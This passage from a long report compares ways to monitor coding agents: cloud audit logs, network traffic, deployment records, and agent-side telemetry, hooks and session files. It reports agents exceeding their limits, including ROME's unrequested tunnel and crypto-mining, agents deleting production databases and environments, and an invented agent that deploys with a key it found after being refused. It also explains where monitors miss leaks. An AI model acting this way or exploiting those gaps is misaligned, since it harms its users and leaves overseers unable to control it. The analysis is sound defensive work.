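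The sequence of calls is more suspicious than the separate calls are. But the early entries do not prove that the agent leaked anything, because someone could have stolen the credentials from the sandbox while the agent was doing ordinary work.

### Why a narrow role gives clearer signals

A developer with administrator credentials might list roles, restart a server and read a dozen buckets in one afternoon, so another request to list roles would hardly be unusual. The report-reader role has one job, so someone could write down its baseline before the agent ran. A request to list roles, create a user or read a different bucket would fall outside that baseline.

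A narrow role also causes AWS to refuse many unwanted actions. If a planted instruction tells an agent with administrator credentials to create a new user, AWS creates the user and records one success among many. If the agent has only the report-reader role, AWS refuses the request and records the error, so the organisation learns about the attempt and no user is created. Sumo Logic's *AWS CloudTrail Logs* shows an example of such a record, with the code AccessDenied and a message identifying the user.

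If the agent's token in the PocketOS case had worked only in staging, its attempt to delete a production volume should have failed. The database would have survived, and someone could have investigated the strange request.

Refusals have ordinary causes too. A new role often lacks a permission it needs, and an agent may retry the failed call several times. Repeated refusals of one expected action therefore usually suggest a badly configured role, while refusals across several unrelated services look more like a search for access. This rule of thumb is not based on measurements, and a harmless agent looking for a workaround could also be refused by several unrelated services.

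CloudTrail can also flag unusual numbers of calls or errors, as AWS's *CloudTrail record contents for Insights events for trails* shows. This might catch an agent that tries hundreds of forbidden actions, but the example above has only one refusal, which may not change the error rate enough to be flagged. A rule for the report-reader role could instead alert on any refused attempt to assume another role.

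The refusals suggest that watching effects is useful, but they occur only because someone first restricted the role. They therefore also give some support to the view that limiting access matters more than detection. Decoy credentials apply the same idea. No legitimate task uses them, so almost any use is suspicious.

### What the cloud log misses

Without data events, the example log would have no GetObject entries. Someone could copy the reports out of the account without any record of who read them, although the log would still show the call to GetCallerIdentity from the new address. AWS charges for recording data events, and a busy bucket can produce many of them, so companies may record them only for their most sensitive storage.

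AWS classifies the calls that its MCP servers pass on for agents as data events. Taken literally, this means that a log limited to management events could record an agent deleting a server through the shell but not the same deletion through MCP. A company should test this before relying on the log.

Records can also arrive late. CloudTrail has a field that marks delayed events and gives the cause, such as heavy traffic, connection problems or a service outage. AWS also says that entries in the log files follow no particular order. A rule that detects a refused request followed by a new address therefore has to sort records by event time and allow for late arrivals.

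Agents that share a role and a session name are as hard to tell apart as agents that share a GitHub token. Separate session names solve much of this problem, as long as each harness sets them correctly. If the shared role has administrator permissions, an agent may also be able to turn off the log. The request to stop logging should leave a record, but later actions may not.

CloudTrail covers only requests to AWS, so it would not have shown the PocketOS deletion request, which went to Railway. If an agent downloads a file from a bucket and uploads it to an unrelated website, CloudTrail can record the download but not the upload.

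The hardest actions to judge are those that the credentials allow but the organisation does not want. In an example from AWS, an agent meant to clean up temporary files mistakes production data for temporary data and deletes it. Each deletion is a valid request from the right role, and it would be no safer if it came from the expected sandbox address.

Something similar happened to alexeyondata when he let Claude Code delete duplicate resources it had identified. The agent switched to Terraform, which creates and removes cloud resources using a state file that lists the resources it manages. Without his noticing, the agent had replaced the current state file with an older one that listed his production system. Terraform then deleted the production database, its visible backups and the infrastructure around it. AWS restored the database about 24 hours later from a backup he could not see.

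An alert on deletions could have fired, but he was expecting deletions that evening and might have dismissed it. To detect the mistake in the cloud log, a monitor would have needed information about which resources belonged to production. The replacement of the state file, which made the cleanup so destructive, happened on his own computer, where CloudTrail records nothing.

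## The case for watching effects: network traffic

An upload missing from the cloud provider's log still has to cross a network, and an organisation that runs that network may have its own record of it. Network logs appeal to people who think watching effects is enough because they can cover every outside service an agent contacts, including services that keep no audit log or belong to an attacker. But most traffic is encrypted, so the logs usually show the destination and amount of data, not its contents.

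### Five places to observe traffic

Suppose an agent uploads a 5 MB file of customer records to a file-sharing site. An organisation could record the upload at five points. The entries below are invented.

| Observation point | Possible entry | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Connection log | Laptop 10.0.4.17 sent 5.1 MB to 203.0.113.9, port 443, at 14:21:06 | Many sites can share one address |
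| Name lookup | 10.0.4.17 looked up "files.example" at 14:21:05 | No volume, and no proof that a connection followed |
| Server name in the handshake | The connection to 203.0.113.9 was for "files.example" | The client supplies the name, and newer encryption can hide it |
| Outbound proxy | User dlee sent 5.1 MB to "files.example" | Some programs may bypass the proxy |
| Decrypting proxy | An upload of customers.csv, with its contents | The machine must trust the proxy's certificate |

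Routers, firewalls and cloud networks can keep connection logs. Before a program connects to a named site, it normally asks a name server for the site's numerical address, and whoever runs the name server can log the request. But machines reuse earlier answers for a while, so a repeat visit may not trigger a new request. A program that already has the numerical address doesn't need to ask for it.

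During the handshake that opens an encrypted web connection, the client normally sends the site's name in readable form. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* (Banstola, Irving and colleagues, 2026) reproduces a real alert from a university's security centre that relied on this name alone. On 6 July 2026, a machine contacted an address made of four common words joined by hyphens, under the domain that the network company Cloudflare uses for free tunnels, which let outsiders reach a program on a private machine. The alert listed the cause as unconfirmed and included a request that the university check whether the traffic was legitimate, because attackers also use these addresses. A sensor first detected the traffic at 14:01 and a case was open by 14:07, so a network signal can arrive quickly, even before anyone knows its cause.

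Finding the person responsible takes more work. At this university, analysts search the logs for the internal address, use records of temporary addresses to match it to a device, and then look up the device's owner. If the owner uses a coding agent, the analysts still don't know whether the owner or the agent made the connection.

An outbound proxy is a server that connects to outside sites on behalf of other machines. It can log the site, the amount of data and, if it requires a login, the user. Programs need the right settings to use the proxy, and Anthropic warns that Claude Code's background agents can miss them. One process runs all of a user's background agents and inherits its settings from the terminal that first started it. If the developer set up the proxy in a different terminal, the agents can run without those settings and show no error. Administrators can avoid this by putting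 the proxy settings in Claude Code's settings file. Coder's *Agent Firewall* instead places a logging proxy around the agent, which also helps separate the agent's traffic from the developer's.

A decrypting proxy ends the encrypted connection, reads the contents and opens a new connection to the real site. Claude Code normally works with one if the company has installed the proxy's certificate in the operating system. The proxy can then read the requests that pass between the harness and the model, including file contents and tool calls. For example, mattpocock's *agent-proxy*, a small program that sits between Claude Code and Anthropic's service, saves each request as a readable document, which shows how much the requests contain. A company that keeps this traffic has something close to an action record, but it still can't read the reasoning, which the vendor encrypts. It also has to protect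 a large store of source code and possibly passwords.

Without decryption, a network log can show the destination, timing and volume of traffic, but not the specific page, account or content. If an agent pushes company code to a stranger's GitHub repository, and the company also uses GitHub, the push looks like any other upload to GitHub. The log can distinguish the push only if the stranger uses a different host or the proxy can read the request. A decrypting web proxy normally cannot read a push over SSH, a separate protocol for secure connections between machines.

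### A coding agent's ordinary traffic

To judge whether a connection is unusual, a monitor needs a baseline of the agent's normal destinations. The agent sends a request to the model vendor in every round of its loop, and it may also make separate connections for signing in, updates and telemetry. If a company uses Claude through a cloud provider such as Amazon, the model traffic goes there instead, so two companies with the same agent can have different baselines.

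Agents also download packages. The sites that GitHub lets its Copilot cloud agent reach by default give a reasonable picture of this traffic. They include registries for twelve programming languages, repositories of operating-system packages, stores of ready-made software environments, and the authorities that issue website certificates. A working agent may also contact the repository host, documentation sites and MCP servers.

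The destinations an agent normally contacts change over time. An earlier list from Anthropic included Statsig and Sentry for telemetry and error reports, while its newer documentation mentions two hosts belonging to Datadog, a monitoring company. A rule that flags every new destination could therefore fire on hundreds of laptops after a routine update.

### Which connections deserve attention

In the invented upload, the company had never contacted the file-sharing site before, which would probably be enough to prompt a check. But legitimate work can also involve new sites, since agents often read unfamiliar documentation and a new package may fetch files from a new server. The direction of the data helps separate these cases. An agent that reads a web page usually receives far more data than it sends, so a new site that receives several megabytes from the agent is more worrying than one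 that sends it the same amount.

Tunnels are a more specific signal. Firewalls commonly block connections from outside while allowing connections from inside. A tunnel gets around this by having a program on the private machine connect outward to a relay, through which outsiders can then reach the machine. A reverse SSH tunnel does this over SSH. In a network log, a tunnel might appear as a long connection to an unfamiliar address or as a lookup of a known tunnel provider. Developers also use tunnels for ordinary purposes, such as showing an unfinished website to a colleague.

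An agent can also make a service public without a tunnel. It might start a web server on a cloud machine to test its work and open the machine's firewall so that anyone can connect. The cloud audit log should record the firewall change, and the connection log would show any visits from outside. Opening the firewall could be a mistake or what the developer requested.

A code formatter or a simple unit test rarely needs to contact an outside server. If it does, the project may contain a malicious package, though some tools check for updates and some tests download sample data. A network log normally identifies only the machine, so detecting this requires security software that records which process opened the connection.

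Routing an agent's own connections separately from those of the code it runs can make such traffic easier to spot. Claude Science, Anthropic's research agent, sends its own connections through the customer's proxy and filters connections from the code it runs against a separate list of permitted sites. A coding agent could do the same, which would keep a test's connection to an unexpected server separate from the harness's requests to the model.

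Rules that block unlisted destinations can also provide evidence. When the firewall around Copilot's cloud agent blocks a request, GitHub adds a warning to the pull request, where a reviewer can see the blocked address and the command that tried to reach it. The firewall covers only processes that the agent starts through its shell tool, so it does not apply to MCP servers or configured set-up steps. GitHub also cautions that sophisticated attacks may bypass it.

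### ROME: firewall alerts during training

A case from a team affiliated with Alibaba shows that network alerts are useful but explain little. *Let It Flow* (2025) describes the development of an agent called ROME. Its training included reinforcement learning, which has a model attempt tasks and strengthens the behaviour that earns high scores. Alibaba Cloud's firewall reported a burst of security violations from the training servers. The flagged activity included attempts to reach internal network resources and traffic that resembled cryptocurrency mining.

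The alerts identified the servers but did not show that an agent was responsible. The team first suspected an ordinary security problem, such as misconfigured egress controls or an outside intruder. The violations then recurred at irregular intervals over several runs. When the team compared the firewall's timestamps with system telemetry and training records, the strange traffic coincided with episodes in which the agent called tools and ran code. The model logs showed the agent starting the actions that led to the traffic.

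*Let It Flow* reports that the agent had opened a reverse SSH tunnel from a cloud machine to an outside address, and that graphics processors meant for training had been mining cryptocurrency. Neither action was requested in the tasks or needed to complete them.

This is fairly good evidence for watching network traffic, because the firewall detected behaviour the team had not anticipated, and it could do so even if the agent's tool log didn't usefully describe the tunnel. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) proposes checking recorded tool calls against written limits, such as a list of permitted hosts. It notes that this could have flagged ROME's tunnel if the agent had opened it through a tool that records the destination, but not if it had done so inside a shell command.

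But the team could not tell from the firewall alerts alone whether an agent or an intruder had caused them. It also needed records of the agent's actions, which it had because it was running the training itself. A company that uses a vendor's agent may have only the alerts.

Much of the account remains unverified. It omits the dates, the number of incidents, the outside address and the amount of cryptocurrency the agent mined, and it includes no extracts from the logs. It also does not indicate whether the team checked the agent's files and tool outputs for planted instructions. The model involved is somewhat unclear because the account attributes the behaviour to reinforcement learning but appears in a section on preparing training data, some of which the team generated by running other models.

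The paper calls the actions "instrumental side effects" of training but reports no experiment testing this explanation. Live Science's *An experimental AI agent broke out of its testing environment* describes the trigger for the mining as unclear. Axios' *This AI agent freed itself and started secretly mining crypto* (2026) reports that neither the researchers nor Alibaba immediately responded to requests for comment. The case is therefore better evidence of how to investigate such an incident than of why an agent would start mining cryptocurrency.

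### Tunnels on a developer's Mac

Elastic describes a case from July 2026 in more detail but never establishes whether the activity was harmful. Elastic sells the detection software involved, so it has an interest in publicising cases where the software found something. Its account includes no detection rate or false alarm rate.

The machine was a developer's Mac with Claude Code installed. On 20 July, Elastic's software flagged tunnel and VPN programs on it as malicious files. A VPN carries a machine's traffic through an encrypted connection to another network, and many companies use one, so Elastic accepts that these alerts may have been noise. Two days later, a rule that fires when a coding agent starts another program produced a spike in alerts. This rule also fires on routine commands, such as checking the status of a Git repository.

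On 23 July, Claude Code was running with settings that reduced permission prompts. A shell under it repeatedly tried a login page at a free tunnel address until the page responded, then sent a username and password and fetched a summary of spending. The session also started Cloudflare's tunnel program to expose a service on the Mac to the internet, and installed background jobs to keep the service and its tunnels running after a logout or restart.

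Elastic found the machine through two separate searches. One started with the reputation of a domain the machine had contacted, as listed on VirusTotal, a service that collects malware verdicts. The other started with alerts about behaviour on the Mac, including one for the background jobs. Rules for unusual network connections also fired, but no single rule covered the whole sequence.

The network evidence alone would have shown contact with tunnel providers. Elastic needed records from the Mac to see that the activity came from shells under Claude Code, that the commands contained a password, and that the background jobs would preserve the tunnel.

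Even with those records, Elastic left open whether the developer was using the agent to manage a local dashboard remotely or something more serious was happening. Asking the developer might have settled the matter quickly, but Elastic does not mention anyone doing so. The alert was useful in either case, because an administration page on a laptop may have been open to the internet. A security team could reasonably close the tunnel before establishing the motive.

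### When a leak looks like normal traffic

Unusual volume is most informative at destinations that normally receive little data. The model vendor receives a lot, because the harness keeps resending earlier messages and tool results. 0xkato's *What Codex Actually Sends to the Model* records a request of 42,980 bytes for a 16-character prompt, most of it instructions, tool definitions and other material that Codex added. In one Claude Code request that mattpocock recorded, the tool definitions alone took up 154,946 bytes. File contents and command output can make later requests much larger.

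As an illustration, suppose a normal session makes 100 requests of 800 kB each:

100 × 0.8 MB = 80 MB

If the agent also sends 5 MB of customer records by the same route, the total rises by about 6%, to 85 MB. Seven extra requests of ordinary size would add slightly more than the leak. Sessions can easily differ by that much, so an alert set low enough to catch the leak would also fire on many harmless sessions.

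An agent can cause this kind of leak just by reading a file, because the harness normally sends the file's contents to the model. If the agent opens customer records it doesn't need for its task, those records can leave the company in a request that looks like any other. An attacker could also plant an instruction for the agent to send the file to the attacker's own account with the same vendor, and the network destination might be identical.

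Claude Code can compress its requests, and NanoGPT, a company that provides access to models, estimates that this kind of request text shrinks to about a fifth of its size. The 80 MB in the example would become about 16 MB on the network. If the customer records were plain text that compressed equally well, they would still add about 6%. But if they were in an already compressed archive, they might remain close to 5 MB and add about 31%. That increase would be easier to notice, although a session with 31 more requests than usual would look similar.

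Sending the same file to a new file-sharing site would be much more conspicuous, because the normal volume there is zero. Volume is little help in detecting stolen passwords and cloud keys, wherever they are sent, because they are usually smaller than a kilobyte.

### Traffic that the company cannot judge or see

Many approved destinations accept uploads, so an agent can send data to a code host, cloud storage service or chat service that the company uses every day. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* gives an example from the 2026 evaluation incidents, in which OpenAI's agents exchanged messages through a package repository provided for downloading software. A list of permitted destinations would not have flagged the messages, because the repository was on it. The paper suggests allowing the agent only to read from the repository, but checking compliance would require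 a record of each operation and its result. An ordinary connection log would not provide this, but the repository's own log or a decrypting proxy might.

A harmful command can also be a small request to a familiar service. In a connection log, the request that deleted PocketOS's database would have appeared as a small amount of encrypted traffic to Railway, an expected destination.

When an agent runs on the vendor's machines, its traffic may never cross the customer's network. According to Anthropic, cloud sessions in its hosted environments connect to repositories from Anthropic-managed infrastructure. The customer's network would show the developer using Anthropic's service, but not the sites the agent contacted. The customer's code host may record the connection, but the source address would be Anthropic's and might not distinguish one session from another. Companies that need to see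 this traffic can use a self-hosted environment, where sessions normally connect from inside the company's own network.

Laptops create a similar gap when developers work from home or travel, because the company's firewall and name server record none of a laptop's traffic if it connects directly through someone else's network. A VPN can route the traffic through the company's network if it covers all the laptop's connections and the developer cannot easily turn it off. Security software on the laptop can also keep recording on outside networks. Elastic's evidence came from such software, so it did not depend on which network the Mac was using.

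## The case for watching effects: deployments and outages

A change can look ordinary in the repository, the cloud log and the network log and still break the product when it goes live. Deployment systems record each release, and most companies keep some record of outages. If watching effects is enough, an organisation should be able to tell from these records whether changes made with an agent fail more often than other changes. To do this, it first has to connect each failure to the work that caused it.

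### Following a change into production

Suppose the login fix works in staging and the company releases it to production, the live system that customers use. A developer merges the agent's pull request, a build server turns the merged code into a runnable package, and a deployment system installs the package on the live servers. If customers then cannot log in, the engineer on duty opens an incident, the company's record of the fault and its repair.

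These steps usually happen in separate systems. To trace the incident back to the agent's session, an investigator needs an identifier that appears in both records at every step.

| Link | Identifier | Where it commonly breaks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Session to commit | Session identifier in the commit message | The agent does not write one, or the developer commits the work by hand |
| Commit to pull request | Commit identifier | Merging can combine the commits into a new one with a new identifier |
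| Pull request to build | Identifier of the merged commit | One build can contain several pull requests |
| Build to deployment | Digest, a fingerprint computed from the package's contents | The deployment record has only a reusable label, such as "latest" |
| Deployment to incident | Deployment identifier in the incident report | Somebody has to decide which deployment, if any, was to blame |

A company can repair the middle links mostly by configuring its tools well, but the two ends are harder. At one end, Copilot's cloud agent links each commit to its session, but an agent on a laptop may not. At the other end, if the company released six changes in the hour before the login failure, the deployment log narrows the search but doesn't identify the cause. Some incidents involve no deployment, such as when a cloud call deletes a database.

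He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, ran into the first of these problems even though a mid-sized software company gave them its private GitHub history and its usage logs for Cursor and Claude Code. They matched the two through company logins, but the logs contained only monthly totals for each developer and did not identify which pull requests an agent wrote. To identify those, the study used a "created-by-ai" label that the company attaches to pull requests. The labels often did not match the logs. Of the 113 developers with no recorded use of either tool, 36 had written at least one labelled pull request. Of the 451 recorded users, 87 had a labelled pull request from before their first month in the logs. Some of these developers had probably used tools that the logs did not cover.

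Releasing changes in batches adds another difficulty. About 30% of the pull requests in this dataset carried the label. If a company with that share released ten pull requests at a time, chosen at random, nearly every release would contain some AI-written code:

1 − 0.7¹⁰ ≈ 97%

The company would have almost nothing left to compare those releases with. It would have to record which pull request caused each failure, or release the pull requests one at a time.

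If live servers are running a package that matches no build and no merged pull request, someone or something bypassed the normal release process. This is one of the few deployment signals that can point to a single act, although engineers also bypass the process in emergencies.

### What the usual measures show

The change failure rate is the share of deployments that fail, usually by causing an outage or needing an urgent repair. It is one of the measures used by DORA, a Google research programme on how teams deliver software. According to RedMonk (2025), this rate never fitted well with DORA's other measures, so in 2024 DORA added the rework rate, the share of deployments that were unplanned and made because of a production problem.

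The revert rate is the share of changes that someone later undoes. Time to recovery is the time from the start of a failure until service returns to normal.

Suppose a company adopts an agent and the company's change failure rate goes up. The agent may not have written the faulty changes, let alone done anything its user did not want. Developers may be releasing larger changes, or the company may have started to report small failures that it used to ignore. Reverts are ambiguous too, because people also revert working code when plans change. A longer time to recovery could mean that nobody understands the agent's code, or that testing now catches the simple faults and only the difficult ones reach production.

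The number of failures can also rise while the failure rate stays the same. At the company that He and colleagues studied, the volume of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level. If each pull request was as likely to cause an outage as before, the company would have had about three times as many outages, and the people on duty might well have wrongly concluded that quality had fallen sharply.

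### When a gap is only noise

Suppose 30 of 500 AI-assisted deployments fail, along with 20 of 500 others. The failure rates are 6% and 4%, so AI-assisted deployments appear 50% more likely to fail. The standard error of the 2-point gap, which measures how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.06 × 0.94 / 500 + 0.04 × 0.96 / 500) ≈ 0.0138, or 1.38 percentage points

The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −0.7 to 4.7 points (1.96 standard errors on either side). The data are therefore compatible with AI-assisted deployments being slightly safer than the others, and also with a gap more than twice the observed one. If the true rates were 6% and 4%, the company would need about 1,900 deployments in each group for an 80% chance of detecting the gap.

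The comparison also gets harder as agents write more of the code. By April 2026, about 90% of new pull requests at the company in He and colleagues' study carried the AI label. If 900 of the 1,000 deployments were AI-assisted and the failure rates stayed the same, the interval would widen to roughly −2.1 to 6.1 points.

### Different tasks, teams and reviewers

A larger sample does not remove confounding, where the groups differ in some other way that affects the result. In the following invented breakdown of the same 1,000 deployments, the agent makes no difference to the failure rate.

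| | AI-assisted | Others |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Simple services | 6 of 300 failed (2%) | 8 of 400 failed (2%) |
| Payment system | 24 of 200 failed (12%) | 12 of 100 failed (12%) |
| All deployments | 30 of 500 failed (6%) | 20 of 500 failed (4%) |

The whole gap arises because developers used the agent more often on the payment system, where changes fail more often whoever makes them.

Real differences between the work done by agents and by people can skew a comparison in either direction. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that agents' pull requests merged faster on average than those written by humans, and suggests that agents may get narrower tasks. Narrower tasks could make agents look safer than they are. A study by He and colleagues found that after a developer adopted AI, their output rose by about 44% in repositories created since 2022, but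 by only 12% in older ones, which was not statistically significant. A company that compared all its AI-written changes with all its other changes would therefore partly be comparing new code with old.

AI-written code is also reviewed differently. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects, humans typically reviewed a smaller share of AI-written pull requests than of others, with a median gap of 8.1 percentage points. The gap disappeared when the results were weighted by contributor, which suggests that some prolific contributors accounted for it. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests written by a person with AI help in open-source projects closed without an explicit review. AI-assisted pull requests from people with little ownership of the code were approved faster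 and with less scrutiny than those from core members, the reverse of the pattern for work without AI. If such changes later failed more often, the lack of review could be as much a cause as the agent.

The best remedy would be to assign similar tasks at random to developers with and without an agent. Companies rarely do this, so the more practical option is to compare changes of similar size to the same service under the same review rules.

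### What the studies have found

The study by He and colleagues has the strongest design of these studies because it followed the same people before and after they started using AI. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer asked engineers to double their merged pull requests within a year. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. The main analysis compares each developer's output with their own earlier output, and uses developers whose AI use did not change to estimate how output would have changed anyway.

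Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times the baseline. In He et al.'s main estimate, a developer's own AI use is associated with a smaller rise, to 1.46 times.

Quality did not visibly collapse. The study describes the merge rate as essentially flat, though it fell from 91% to 85%. The share of pull requests that were reverts declined slightly. In the two weeks after an AI-labelled pull request was merged, its author was more likely to open a bug fix in the same repository, but the likelihood of opening a new feature there rose by nearly as much, so these authors seem to have been busier in general.

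This is moderately reassuring, but the study has no release or incident records, and its revert rate doesn't include outages that teams repaired with a new change instead of a revert. After the target was set, AI-labelled pull requests were 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts, but this measures how often they undid other changes, not how often they were undone themselves.

Over the same period, the share of pull requests with any human review fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written human comment fell from about 39% to 21%. With fewer people reading the code, a harmful change that breaks nothing is more likely to stay in place, and the revert rate would not reveal it.

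Splunk's *State of DevOps 2025* reports DORA's survey finding that AI use goes with faster delivery but also with more failed changes, more rework and slower resolution of problems. According to cusy's *DORA Report 2025*, the finding on speed reversed the previous year's result, while the instability persisted. These are correlations, and teams under pressure to release quickly might both use more AI and break things more often. DORA also reports its effects in standard deviations, which its lead, Nathen Harvey, described to TechTarget as relative numbers, so they do not translate into a number of extra failures per hundred deployments.

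The findings of He et al. and DORA could both be right, since He et al. count reverts at a single well-resourced company, while DORA surveys many teams about their delivery.

Faros AI's *Key Takeaways from the DORA Report 2025* gives a much more alarming figure, a 242.7% rise in incidents per pull request. It comes from Faros's own 2026 telemetry, not from DORA, and Faros sells software for measuring engineering teams. Pull requests in its data also grew 51.3% in size. If risk rose in proportion to size, that would explain a 1.5-fold increase in incidents per pull request, but the reported increase was 3.4-fold. Changes in review, tasks or incident reporting could account for some of the rest, so the figure is a reason to investigate but is not an estimate of the harm agents do.

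### The dispute over Amazon's outages

In December 2025, AWS's Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, failed in one region in mainland China. Four people familiar with the matter described a 13-hour interruption to the Financial Times, whose account GeekWire relays. They said engineers had let Amazon's coding agent Kiro make changes, and that Kiro had decided to "delete and recreate the environment". Several employees said it was the second recent disruption to involve an AI tool.

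Quinn (2026), in *2 Ways to Correct the Financial Times at AWS (So Far)*, dates Amazon's rebuttal to around 20 February 2026. Amazon blamed user error, specifically a misconfigured role, and said any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. It called the claim of a second AWS event "entirely false", and a spokesperson later told GeekWire that this event had happened elsewhere in Amazon. Amazon also introduced mandatory peer review for production access.

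The two sides disagree less than their tone suggests. Jacobs, in *Amazon says AWS AI tools were involved in two outages*, quotes Amazon as calling the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence" and reports that the engineer had broader permissions than expected. The outage may have required both the agent's decision and the excessive permissions. If so, asking which one to blame is not very useful.

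The next dispute concerned Amazon's shopping site. NDTV, citing Business Insider's report on internal documents, describes two outages in March 2026. Amazon's AI tool Q partly triggered the first, on 2 March, which lost 120,000 orders. The second, on 5 March, lost 6.3 million orders after a production change went out without the formal documentation and approval process. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents seen by CNBC and the Financial Times originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents". *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of the document and found that the reference had disappeared before the meeting to discuss it.

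In its second rebuttal, Amazon said that the recent outages were unrelated to one another, that none involved AI-written code, and that only one involved AI tools. In that case, an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki.

The accounts of what followed also conflict. The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code* repeats the Financial Times' report that junior and mid-level engineers would need a senior engineer to sign off on AI-assisted changes. Rogelberg (2026), in *'Proceed with caution'*, reports that Amazon told Fortune it had no such requirement. NDTV instead describes a 90-day "code safety reset" for about 335 critical retail systems, under which engineers need two reviewers and must document their changes. As described, the reset applies whether or not AI was involved, so it is compatible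 with Amazon's denial. The reported senior sign-off rule contradicts that denial, unless Amazon considered the rule and then dropped it.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter, because the press relied on unnamed employees and internal documents, and Amazon, which has the full records, also sells coding agents. Even with the records, the answer would depend on what counts as AI-assisted. If an engineer takes bad advice from an AI tool and makes the change personally, the deployment looks like human work. If an agent deletes a cloud environment, there may be no commit to label. A count based on labelled pull requests could have missed both incidents in which Amazon accepts that AI tools were involved.

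### One bad change among hundreds

Failure rates describe groups of changes, so they are poorly suited to finding a single unwanted act. If an agent sabotaged one release out of 500 and 20 of the others failed as usual, the failure rate would be 4.2% instead of 4%, a difference that chance could easily produce. An engineer might still discover the sabotage while investigating the outage, but the failure rate would not have helped. If the agent had copied customer records or left a backdoor, there might be no outage to investigate.

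Failure rates are more useful for setting policy. If an agent's database changes fail three times as often as comparable changes over hundreds of releases, a company has good reason to require more review for them, whether or not the failures are honest mistakes.

All this evidence arrives after release. A company can limit the damage by sending a new version to a small share of its servers first and watching for errors, but some faults take much longer to appear. *AI Is Writing Code Faster Than We Can Read It* (Woodruff, 2026) summarises Microsoft's initial report on an outage of its Outlook and Teams services in November 2026. In July, Microsoft had released a fix containing a bug that made servers lock up only under a certain kind of load. The bug was in production for more than three months before it caused the outage, so a change failure rate calculated in August would have counted the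 July release as a success. Microsoft said that AI agents had nothing to do with the outage, but an agent's mistake could stay hidden in the same way.

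## The case for recording the agent's own actions

An engineer who traces an outage to one deployment still has to find out what the agent did before it, and the records discussed so far show this poorly. Suppose the agent lacks permission to deploy the login fix, finds a key in a neighbouring billing project and uses it to deploy. The code host logs a push by the developer. The cloud provider logs a call made with the billing project's key, and the network log shows a connection from a laptop to the cloud provider. Each entry is accurate, but none records that an agent was involved or that all three came from one session.

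People who hold the second view think that only a record made where the agent runs can join these fragments. Such a record also covers actions with no downstream effect. Coding agents on Elastic's machines read files about four times as often as they ran shell commands, and most of those reads would not appear in another service's log. The investigations of ROME and of the tunnels on a developer's Mac also depended on records of what the agent had run, because investigators could not explain the traffic from the network alerts alone.

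### One command in four records

In this invented case, the agent deploys by running `./deploy.sh staging --key ../billing/deploy.key`. Four methods can record this action at its source, and each captures a different part of it.

The first is the vendor's telemetry, which Claude Code can export in a common standard called OpenTelemetry. This telemetry includes events, which are single log entries, and traces, which link a prompt to the model requests and tool calls that followed it. Traces are in beta and have to be turned on separately. For each tool call, a trace shows how long the agent waited for permission and how long the tool ran.

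By default, Claude Code redacts prompts and tool arguments from traces too, along with the content a tool handled. A default trace of the deployment would show which session used the shell tool, but not the command or the path of the borrowed key. Administrators can restore these fields with three settings. Even then, Claude Code records a tool's output only if the call succeeds, so the error message that prompted the agent to look for another key might be missing.

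Hooks are scripts like the one Elastic attached to Cursor's loop. Claude Code runs them before and after every tool call, except calls to the tool that ends a conversation. According to Anthropic, the hook that runs before a call receives the session's identifier, the working folder, the permission mode, and the tool's name and input. For the deployment, this hook would receive the whole command before it ran and could block it. Elastic chose to have its 280-line Cursor script approve every action and then log it, so that a fault in the script cannot hold up a developer's work.

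A hook receives the text of a command, which may not reveal much about what the command does. If `deploy.sh` opens a second key or contacts another server, the hook's entry will not show it.

Session files are the transcripts that agents save on the user's disk. *Blacklight* (Kramer, 2026) lists where Codex, Claude Code, Cursor and Google's Antigravity keep them, mostly in hidden folders in the user's home directory. They can contain the user's requests, commands, code and debugging output. In the deployment case, the file would probably show, in order, the developer's request, the refused first attempt, the search that found the key and the final command. It may also contain whatever the agent read just before the search, so it is the best of the four for judging whether a planted instruction was involved. Session files still lack the raw reasoning, as McCanna found when he opened his own.

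The fourth method uses operating-system events. An operating system tracks which process started which, so a monitor can trace `deploy.sh` back to the shell that ran it, and then to the agent. A command that the developer types in the same terminal has no agent in its chain of parent processes. In the Mac case, one of Elastic's own rules fired when a coding agent started another program, so Elastic's claim that security software cannot distinguish an agent's actions from the developer's is too strong.

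Process ancestry takes work to set up. Hernández and Lo Prete (2026), in *AI coding agents are running on your machines*, examined three agents for the security company Sysdig. Codex runs as its own program and Claude Code as a bundled one, but Gemini CLI runs inside the same Node interpreter as many unrelated programs, so a rule based only on the program's name would confuse it with them. The volume of records is another difficulty. In one session where the developer received a single reply, the agent went through five rounds of its loop in ten seconds and the monitor recorded 64 program launches.

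| Record | What it would contain for the deployment | What it would lack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Telemetry with traces on, other settings at default | A shell call in a named session, the wait for permission, the running time | The command |
| Hook | The full command, the folder and the session, before the command runs | What the script does |
| Session file | The request, the earlier failure, the command and its output | The raw reasoning |
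| Operating-system events | The agent starting a shell and the shell starting `deploy.sh`, the opening of the billing key, the outgoing connection | The request and the session's identifier |

These records are more useful together. The hook's input includes the path of the session file, so an investigator can go from a suspicious command to the conversation around it. The investigator can also use the time and process to match the command to operating-system events, and the time and key to match those events to the cloud log.

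Telemetry can also help repair the broken link between a session and a deployment. When tracing is on, shell commands inherit an identifier for the tool call that started them. A company's deployment script could copy this identifier into the deployment record, identifying the session even if nobody had labelled the commit.

Elastic's experience suggests that this kind of recording is practical for a large company. In the first two months after its rollout in May 2026, its script recorded over 13 million events from more than 1,100 machines, or roughly 200 per machine per day. The log also showed, as no other record had, that developers had connected their agents to more than 300 different MCP servers, 86% of which had only one or two users each.

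### Does the developer's approval make a record unnecessary?

Many agents ask permission before running a risky command. If developers read these requests carefully, a company might reasonably rely on them instead of logging the agent's actions.

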